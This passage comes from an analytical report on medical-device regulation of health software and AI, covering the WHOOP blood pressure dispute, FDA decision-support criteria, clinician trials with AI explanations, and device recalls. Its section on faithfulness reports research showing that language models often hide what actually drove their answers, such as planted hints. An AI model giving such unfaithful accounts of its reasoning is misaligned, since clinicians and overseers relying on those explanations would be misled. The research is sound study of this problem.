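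*Snitem* (2017) concerned software that Philips sold for use in intensive care and anesthesia. One function used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that software with such a function is a medical device in respect of that function, even though it doesn't act directly on the body. It also accepted that when a program combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones have to meet device requirements.

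The two rulings are compatible because the court started each time from the purpose the manufacturer gave the product. BioSemi sold a measuring instrument for non-medical use, whereas Philips sold a function that helped clinicians prescribe for particular patients. The regulation's introductory recitals also exclude general-purpose software, even when people use it in health care. A chatbot developer whose materials avoid medical claims therefore seems to have a better argument in the EU than in the United States. A separate health feature that analyzed a user's own records would be harder to defend, because a court following *Snitem* could assess that feature on its own.

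### The WHOOP dispute

The fitness-band company WHOOP tested the US rule with Blood Pressure Insights, a feature it introduced in 2025. According to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates it once with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. Each morning it then estimates systolic and diastolic pressure (the pressure when the heart beats and when it rests) from heart rate, heart-rate variability and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP says it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated the results against clinical readings. The company had FDA clearance for its electrocardiogram feature but hadn't sought clearance for Blood Pressure Insights.

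The FDA met with WHOOP twice in May, received a letter from the company in June, and sent it a formal warning, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), on July 14. The timing was awkward because less than a month earlier, as Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) note in *Blood Pressure Rising*, the US health secretary had told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

The FDA mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so a product designed to give one is intended for diagnosis whether or not its maker mentions disease. The agency pointed out that it had long cleared blood pressure monitors whose labeling didn't mention hypertension. It also quoted the phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights" from WHOOP's marketing, and noted that the feature showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange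 gauge that indicated a target range.

WHOOP had included disclaimers, but the FDA decided that they couldn't outweigh what the product was designed to do. The agency also noted that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The 2021 proviso restricts this kind of evidence for authorized devices used by professionals. WHOOP had no authorization for the feature and sold it to consumers, so the FDA could use the evidence.

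WHOOP replied that the feature helped members understand how their bodies responded to daily life, and wasn't for diagnosing or treating anything. Its June letter had relied on a part of the Cures Act that excludes software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. WHOOP compared blood pressure to breathing rate and heart-rate variability, which wearables already report without clearance. Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the company refused in August to disable the feature.

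The company had a point that the "inherently associated" theory is too broad. Doctors also use heart rate in diagnosis, and fitness watches have displayed it for years without FDA review. The agency's argument about risk was stronger. A falsely low reading from the band could wrongly reassure someone with hypertension. A doctor who then measured a high value might attribute it to nervousness in the clinic, and treatment could come late or not at all. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the patient might have no other warning.

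No court ruled on the dispute. On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued new guidance, without first asking for public comment, that allowed some wearables to estimate blood pressure as wellness products. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) calls this a departure from the agency's 2025 position. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, go further and write that the new language "guts" the warning letter, where in their view the FDA had invented the idea of inherent association.

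FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) treats a sensor-based product as a wellness product only if the sensor is non-invasive, the output is solely for wellness, and the product is not meant to replace an authorized device or prompt specific clinical action. If the product shows values that mimic clinical ones, the maker must have validated them. The product must not refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or claim to be medical or clinical grade. The FDA will look for such references and claims in the interface and functions as well as in the labeling and advertising. The "medical-grade" line in WHOOP's original marketing would still be a problem. So would a chatbot's tendency to name diseases, although the FDA wrote this part of the guidance for sensors.

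WHOOP changed the feature. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the changes included new boundaries on the dial, so that users wouldn't think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. The FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. Its letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), states that the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for the product "as modified", and that this does not cover other products or further changes.

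WHOOP kept its feature, but the FDA did not concede that the feature had never been a device. The difference matters because Congress has excluded some wellness software from the definition of a device, while the FDA chooses not to regulate other wellness products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, low-risk software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease falls outside the legal definition. Software that links a healthy lifestyle to reducing the risk or impact of a chronic disease goes unregulated only at the FDA's discretion, and a later administration could change that by revising the guidance. A product can also fall under the wellness policy without the FDA having found it safe or accurate.

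### When a disclaimer fails

WHOOP's first disclaimers failed to persuade the FDA because the company still showed users on screen what it told them in small print to ignore. Courts have reasoned similarly about cruder products. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that products labeled as incense and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the circumstances showed that the seller meant them as cocaine substitutes. In later cases, juries convicted people who had sold synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption" or prescription-drug ingredients marked "for research only".

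Avoiding medical claims protects a product from FDA regulation best when the product has no medical effect. Honey has no particular therapeutic effect, but a seller in the 1960s brought it under drug law by advertising it as a cure. If a product does affect the body, leaving out the claim doesn't automatically exempt it from FDA regulation, according to the Federal Register. Software that works out a likely diagnosis is closer to this second kind of product, because a user can act on the output as a diagnosis even if the seller calls it educational.

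These precedents need some care, though, because the people selling fake incense had hardly any honest market for it and used the disclaimer to hide the only use that buyers cared about. A fitness band or a chatbot has plenty of ordinary uses, so a court may be more willing to believe that its maker meant the disclaimer. *Brain Products* supports this view, because BioSemi's system could be used for non-medical research.

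A maker can strengthen a disclaimer by changing the product to match it, as WHOOP did with its dial. A chatbot developer could similarly add a scope check that stops the system from offering a diagnosis. If the system gives a confident diagnosis followed by a disclaimer that it doesn't diagnose, the disclaimer contradicts the answer, and both the design and the output are evidence against the developer.

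Making a product match its disclaimer leaves users less informed. Under the 2026 guidance, a wellness product may suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading falls outside the range for wellness use, but it must not name a disease or describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will learn that they should seek advice but not why. They also doubt that makers can determine a "range appropriate for general wellness use" if it has to differ from the clinical range. A band that followed the guidance could show a user a worrying number and recommend a visit to the doctor, but leave out the explanation that would help the user decide how soon to go.

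## Explanations as a condition for exemption from device rules

The wellness policy gives makers a reason to explain less, but US law encourages more explanation in decision-support software for health professionals. Such software stays outside device regulation only if the professional can check the basis for its advice. This condition is based on the assumption that a professional who can see the reasons will notice when the advice is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption in several trials, with mixed results.

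### The four criteria

The FDA explains how it reads the Cures Act's four criteria in guidance that it reissued on January 29, 2026, and that makers don't have to follow. In brief, the criteria are:

1. Inputs. The function uses no medical images, laboratory-test signals, or patterns or signals from sensors.
2. Medical information. It works from information about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
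3. Recommendations. Its advice on prevention, diagnosis or treatment goes to a health professional.
4. Independent review. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Under the inputs criterion, the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. A single glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Exempt software may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. The agency accepts that inputs fall on a continuum, and it treats some similar examples differently. Exempt software may use a lung patient's average number of steps per day, but software that interprets five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable monitor is a device.

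The medical-information criterion requires the information's relevance to patient care to be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines, textbooks and peer-reviewed studies. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't address tools that instead draw on novel data or emerging evidence.

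Software that meets all four criteria needs no clinical trial or FDA submission under device law. The professional's check replaces the agency's, so much depends on whether that check works. The health secretary can still bring a function back under device law by issuing an order, after notice and public comment, finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

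### What the FDA wants makers to disclose

For the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give professionals the following information.

| Subject | What the maker should disclose |
|---|---|
| Use | The product's purpose or intended use |
| Users | The health professionals it is for |
| Patients | The intended patient population |
| Inputs | The medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be |
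| Method | A plain-language summary of the approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modeling or machine learning |
| Data | Enough about the data for a professional to judge whether they represent the professional's own patients, and whether the maker developed and validated the software on separate datasets |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including any patient groups in which performance varies widely or nobody has tested it |
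| This patient | Relevant details of the case, and any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected |

The rows on use, users and patients amount to a short intended-use statement. A maker that follows the guidance therefore writes one even for software that is not a device, although no reviewer has to approve it.

The FDA wants this information in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also wants the details that matter most to the decision to come first, with more available on request, so that professionals aren't overloaded. These aims can conflict, because a full description of a complicated model may be too long for a doctor to read between appointments, and a short one may leave out why the model fails on some patients.

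Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show that disclosures can determine whether a program is treated as a device. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It qualifies for the exclusion because it provides the full study reports, explains the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The other program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but the FDA treats it as a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify which studies match the patient.

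A large dataset doesn't make up for missing explanations. In another example, a maker trains software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The labeling describes the purpose, users, patients and outputs. The software is still a device, because the professional can't tell what information it takes from the patient's record, whether the results would generalize to other patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

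The guidance says that makers may sometimes need usability tests to check whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. At an FDA town hall in March 2026, Faruq and Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations for those tests, though it may ask for results if it doubts that a product qualifies. A maker can therefore disclose everything on the list without first showing that doctors who read the disclosures catch more errors.

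### Urgent decisions, single recommendations and patients

The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. It also says automation bias increases in urgent situations. A hospital sepsis alarm is therefore a device, even if its maker documents it thoroughly.

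The FDA's 2022 guidance put the limit on time-critical decisions under the recommendations criterion, and critics objected that the statute contained no such limit. The 2026 version moves the limit to the independent-review criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency also moved its discussion of automation bias there. Covington considers the overall approach unchanged and says the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

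At the town hall, Faruq and Deoras said that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still qualify for the exemption. The test is whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. This test is sensible, but a maker can't always know whether its software meets it, since the same warning might reach one doctor at a desk and another in the middle of an emergency.

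The FDA also changed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 it read the recommendations criterion as requiring a list of options, which made little sense when only one was medically appropriate. It still thinks a specific output or directive fails the criterion, but it now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

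As with some wellness products, this is a choice not to enforce the law, so the software remains a device. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how to decide that only one option is appropriate. This is awkward because a doctor may be using the software to find out whether there are other options. If the software wrongly rules out a second diagnosis, it will look as though only one answer is appropriate.

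Software for patients or caregivers doesn't qualify for the exclusion, however well it explains its outputs. A consumer chatbot that recommends treatments, for example, can't qualify by citing good medical sources. Covington notes that the FDA proposed in earlier drafts of the guidance not to enforce the rules for certain consumer tools, but left this out of the final versions in 2022 and 2026.

### How a heart-risk program becomes a regulated device

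In an FDA example of how the criteria work together, a program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. A health professional then considers the result. Faruq and Deoras identify in their slides which criterion each version of the program fails.

| Version | Criteria it fails | Treatment by the FDA |
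|---|---|---|
| The original program | Recommendations, because it gives one specific output | A device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements |
| The same program with genetic data of no established relevance to the result | Inputs and medical information | A device under active oversight |
| The same program, predicting an event in the next 24 hours | Independent review | A device under active oversight |

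The original version gets this treatment only if a single risk score is clinically appropriate and the maker enables independent review. Under the guidance's general rules, other changes could also disqualify it. If the maker sent the score to patients, the program would fail the recommendations criterion for a different reason, which this enforcement policy wouldn't cover. If the program read the heart's electrical trace, it would fail the inputs criterion. If the maker concealed which data the program used, a doctor couldn't independently review the basis for the score.

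In this part of the law, the form of the information matters as well as its medical meaning. Under the guidance, if the medical record lists a patient's status for BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, an exempt program can use it to suggest more frequent mammograms. But the guidance treats a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine as a pattern, so a program that analyzes one isn't exempt, even if it uses the file to recommend approved treatments.

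The maker of the 24-hour version could use the same inputs, publish the same validation results and explain each score in the same way. The program would still fail the independent-review criterion, because the doctor would have too little time to use the explanation. Whether a program meets the criterion therefore depends partly on the user's circumstances, and better documentation isn't always enough.

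### Three kinds of explanation

In the guidance, the "basis" of a recommendation covers at least three kinds of information. Checkable sources are the guidelines, studies or drug labels that support the recommendation, which a doctor can read and compare with the patient's condition. A development record describes how the maker built and tested the system, on whose data and with what results, and is the same for every patient. A reasoning report describes what led the system to its output in a particular case.

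The FDA asks for all three, but is least definite about the reasoning report. It recommends that makers identify their sources and describe development and validation. For each patient, it recommends showing relevant details and gaps in the data, and adds that seeing how the software applied its logic "will aid" the professional. Its examples are stricter. The mammogram program doesn't qualify for the exemption, partly because the professional can't see which variables influenced the recommendation.

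In simpler software, the sources and the reasoning report can be almost the same. The guidance describes a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease by matching a patient's record to a practice guideline. When the program shows which of the guideline's criteria the patient meets, it also shows how it produced the list. If a recommendation is wrong, a doctor who finds an incorrect laboratory value in the match has found a cause of the error.

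A language model can produce a similar-looking explanation that lacks the same connection to its answer. It can cite a real guideline and argue sensibly for a treatment even when a stray remark in the patient's notes determined the answer. In its guidance, the FDA doesn't ask makers to test whether a reasoning report is faithful. When asked about language models at the town hall, Faruq and Deoras said that such a function may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review, and referred makers to the existing recommendations. The agency's later discussion paper on devices that use generative AI drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

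An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a doctor confirms in a current guideline that a drug suits the patient, that is a good reason to prescribe it, however the model arrived at the suggestion. But this check doesn't show whether the model relied on a shortcut that will fail for the next patient. Finding that out requires a faithful report of the model's reasoning or test results from patients for whom the shortcut doesn't work.

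### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Jabbour and colleagues tested this directly in a randomized study published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. The clinicians assessed two cases alone and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

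About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of how the heatmaps were supposed to help. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which are common at that age but don't indicate pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

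| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

These changes are from a baseline accuracy of 73%. With the biased model, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A useful benefit is still possible, but the study gives no good evidence of one. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the loss.

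The result is a problem for the idea behind the independent-review criterion, because the heatmaps contained a clue to the model's mistake and most of the benefit still didn't appear. But the clinicians were answering a survey about written cases, without a real patient to examine, and a heatmap is only one kind of reasoning report. The FDA would also regard this software as a device, because it analyzes X-rays. We can't tell from this study how well a doctor would do with a guideline and a list of matching criteria.

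Later imaging studies have also found little benefit from visual explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw explanations comparing parts of each image with images from the model's training data, but this further change was too small to distinguish from chance.

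The average hid large differences between participants. Some did better with explanations and others did worse, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, including their experience, predicted which. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Confidence rose slightly overall. The study is far from conclusive because it had only ten participants, doing a task they don't normally do by eye, but it suggests that a maker can't judge an explanation from the reactions of one or two doctors.

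*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a visual explanation as well. Only the first improvement was statistically significant.

### Written explanations from language models

Written explanations may work better because a doctor can compare each step with medical knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and short descriptions. One group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

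The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw a diagnosis with little explanation. The ranked list did not clearly improve accuracy over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice only partly support this conclusion. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed an incorrect diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw little or no explanation. The reasoning doesn't seem to have made wrong advice easier to reject. Part of the advantage could come from the advice itself, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether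 the advice was correct, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats.

The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the diagnosis was correct, they accepted it 90.8% of the time with a correct explanation and 94.0% of the time with a flawed one. They may have recognized the right diagnosis themselves. Still, if they were checking the steps closely, a flawed explanation should have made them hesitate more often.

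Radiologists did worst with the ranked list when the model's advice was wrong. They accepted an incorrect top suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time, more than twice as often as in the other groups. The FDA's recommendations criterion favors lists of options because they leave the decision to the professional, and this result casts some doubt on that reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything that isn't on it. The comparison isn't exact, since the model made different mistakes in each format and was wrong on only four of the 20 step-by-step cases. But the result is a reason to test lists before assuming that they protect a doctor's judgment.

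GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the groups that received its advice. Nicolson and colleagues also found that their model did better alone, with an average error of 9.4 days. Doctors who seem to be reviewing carefully are therefore sometimes overruling correct advice. Review can still be useful, because a model's rare mistakes can be serious and the doctor may have information the model lacks. But a maker can't assume that adding a reviewer improves accuracy.

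Other evidence is mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often increased trust in effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

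These studies suggest that some explanations help some clinicians, but that wrong advice remains harmful with or without them. None of the trials tested the FDA's complete list of disclosures, so they can't show that the list fails. They do show that giving a professional a chance to review advice doesn't establish that the review works.

### Training, experience and the order of advice

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included lessons on evaluating AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

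Physicians who received the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Around 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. A considerable effect remained after the course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

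Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made every suggestion correct for the first ten mammograms, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the system.

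The difference between professionals and patients appears even larger. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. Written explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. These were the largest gain and the largest loss among the kinds of AI assistance the researchers tested.

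If those figures are percentage points and apply to other uses, a tool with explanations would improve laypeople's accuracy overall if it was right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). Many tools could be that accurate. But the average gain would do little for people persuaded by a fluent wrong answer, who could not easily tell that they had been misled.

Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more often than experienced doctors did. These findings support the FDA's decision to limit the exclusion to software for professionals, though a license is only a rough guide to who can judge an explanation, since a newly qualified doctor may be closer to a student than to a specialist at this.

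Columbia DBMI reports that physicians were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion, and that explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect. A maker could have the software ask the doctor to enter a diagnosis before it shows one. The FDA's list of disclosures covers what the doctor should see but includes little about when the doctor should see it.

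Another option is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Inaccurate AI predictions made their treatment decisions worse, and withholding the unreliable ones recovered part of the loss. But when the AI gave no prediction, clinicians became more likely to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated. This happened only among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. Some of them may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't need treatment, much as a clinic might mistake "no result" from IDx-DR for "no disease". A scope check therefore needs to show why it has stopped and what the user should do next.

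### Is the stated reasoning faithful?

Even an attentive expert can be misled if the explanation doesn't describe what determined the output. For images, Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many heatmap methods produce pictures that don't depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with language models, whose explanations other researchers have found to be unfaithful. Their own trial measured only whether explanations were correct, and a medically correct explanation can still be unfaithful.

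Researchers can measure faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the change's influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

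In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that consistently answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably justifying an answer it reached for some other reason. The revised version of the paper reports rates of unfaithful reasoning of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

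The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had already changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted pairs of ordinary questions, most of which gave the model little reason to contradict itself. A developer that advertised "99.96% faithful reasoning" based on the reversed questions would omit the conditions under which the reasoning is least reliable. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and neither involved decisions about real patients.

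The hint experiment has a medical counterpart. Suppose a nurse's note says that a patient probably has pneumonia, and a language model adopts this diagnosis but writes an explanation that mentions only the cough, the fever and the blood test. The doctor would seem to have two independent opinions, but the model would only have repeated the nurse's. Even if every symptom in the explanation were real and every cited guideline accurate, the doctor would have no way to see that the model had taken its diagnosis from the note.

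## Whether stated limits hold in practice

A doctor can't easily detect a hidden influence on a model's answer. A limit on a product's use should be easier to respect, because the maker has written it down and, for an authorized device, the FDA has a copy. But the limit may not reach the people who use the product. A hospital usually learns about a product from its advertising, which may omit the limit, and staff may see only an alert or a result on a screen.

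### Advertising and the FDA record

In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared what makers told customers about AI with the FDA record. They found 119 devices with significant software components among the 510(k) submissions that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. For each device, they read the submission's public summary and whatever marketing material they could find.

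A device was classed as "discrepant" if its website advertised AI, or used terms such as "machine learning" or "algorithm", but its summary didn't mention AI capabilities and the FDA's public list of AI devices didn't include it. A device was "contentious" if the marketing only hinted at AI with words such as "smart". Of the 119 devices, 15 (12.6%) were discrepant and 8 (6.7%) were contentious. The marketing for the other 96 matched the summaries, and for 52 of those, neither mentioned AI.

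One discrepant device was NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its advertising promised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics" and said the system could identify brain diseases. The FDA summary described it as an aid to standard practice that measures and displays blood flow, and mentioned an algorithm but nothing more about AI.

Clark and colleagues compared claims about technology, not about diseases or patients, so their study doesn't measure how often companies advertise devices for unauthorized uses, though it is sometimes taken that way. It would count a device as discrepant whether the company had exaggerated by relabeling an old algorithm as "AI" or had added a new diagnostic function that may need a new clearance. The word "algorithm" is also a weak criterion, since almost all software contains one. For some devices, the researchers couldn't get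 much marketing material without asking the company for a demonstration, so they may have missed claims that sales staff make in person.

Even so, for about one device in eight, a hospital that checked the FDA summary for evidence on an AI feature it had read about would find no mention of the feature. The hospital couldn't tell whether the FDA had reviewed the feature under another name or hadn't seen it at all.

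### What the public summaries leave out

Even when the summary and the advertising agree, the summary may say too little for a hospital to check whether the device suits its patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023.

| Information in the public summary | Devices | Share of 691 |
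|---|---|---|
| Any details of a study's design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Whether the data were collected before or after the study began | 305 | 44.1% |
| Study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| An assessment of bias | 60 | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics of the patients | 31 | 4.5% |

Only six of the studies were randomized trials. For 252 of the 305 devices whose summaries described data collection, the maker used only existing records or images. IDx-DR had its own clinical trial, so it is a poor guide to the evidence behind a typical AI device.

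When a public summary omits demographics, the maker may still have given the FDA a full breakdown by age and sex, but the hospital has only the summary. In the MHRA's hypothetical gall bladder example, reviewers found that most of the patients were women and that none was younger than 43, so they narrowed the claim to match. A hospital couldn't detect such limits from a summary without demographics.

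Small samples would limit what makers could say about subgroups even if they published everything. The median sample size, among summaries that gave one, was 300. Suppose 30 of those 300 patients had the disease and the software found 27 of them. The observed sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 97%. Splitting the patients by sex would leave around 15 cases in each group, too few to distinguish any but a very large difference from chance. A statement that a device works "in adults" may therefore rest on a study too small to detect a serious weakness in, for example, older women.

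Evidence that devices improve patients' health is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) covers every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and combines the FDA's records with searches for published studies and registered trials. The lack of outcome testing doesn't mean that the other devices broke their intended-use statements. Most such statements are promises to detect or measure something, which a device can do accurately without improving patients' health. A buyer who reads "FDA-cleared" as "shown to help patients" is assuming a benefit that the maker usually hasn't claimed.

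### Recalls

If weak evidence lets unsuitable devices through, some should have problems after release. A recall is one sign of such problems, though the maker often corrects the product rather than withdrawing it from the market. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%). Half of these recalls came within 1.2 years of authorization.

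The FDA had authorized many of the devices only recently, so the data don't include recalls that will happen later. The share that makers eventually recall will therefore be higher than 4.8%, and the typical delay before a recall will probably be longer than 1.2 years.

The recalled devices had little public evidence behind them. Only 13 of the 43 had reported clinical performance studies, and only four of those 13 gave details of the study design. One gave results by sex and two by age. These figures don't show that missing studies lead to recalls, because they don't cover devices that were never recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) addresses this with a statistical model of recall risk, in which missing information about clinical performance was among the strongest factors associated with higher risk. Few devices left the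 market altogether.

An association between recalls and a lack of clinical validation has several possible explanations. Clinical studies may catch faults before release, or the companies that run them may be more careful generally, including with software updates. The type of company may also matter. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether recalls were associated with the maker being publicly traded as well as with a lack of clinical validation. Users also have more chances to notice a fault in a device used in thousands of hospitals than in one used in a dozen.

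A count of recalls also doesn't distinguish a device that failed on the patients named in its labeling from one that staff used on other patients. These problems call for different remedies, because in the first case the device didn't work as described in its intended-use statement, while in the second staff didn't keep to the stated limit.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of hospital AI involved a product that the FDA had not authorized. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built a model into that software to warn staff when a patient was at risk. Hospitals could switch it on without any FDA-reviewed statement of which patients it suited. (Under the FDA's current guidance, a time-critical sepsis alarm counts as a device.)

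In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on hospitalized patients at the University of Michigan. The model separated patients with sepsis from other patients much less well than Epic had reported. It missed most sepsis cases but still sent staff many alerts, most of them about patients who didn't have sepsis.

Researchers usually measure this ability to separate patients, called discrimination, by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of Epic's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't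 have used a single figure from the vendor to predict how well the model would perform there.

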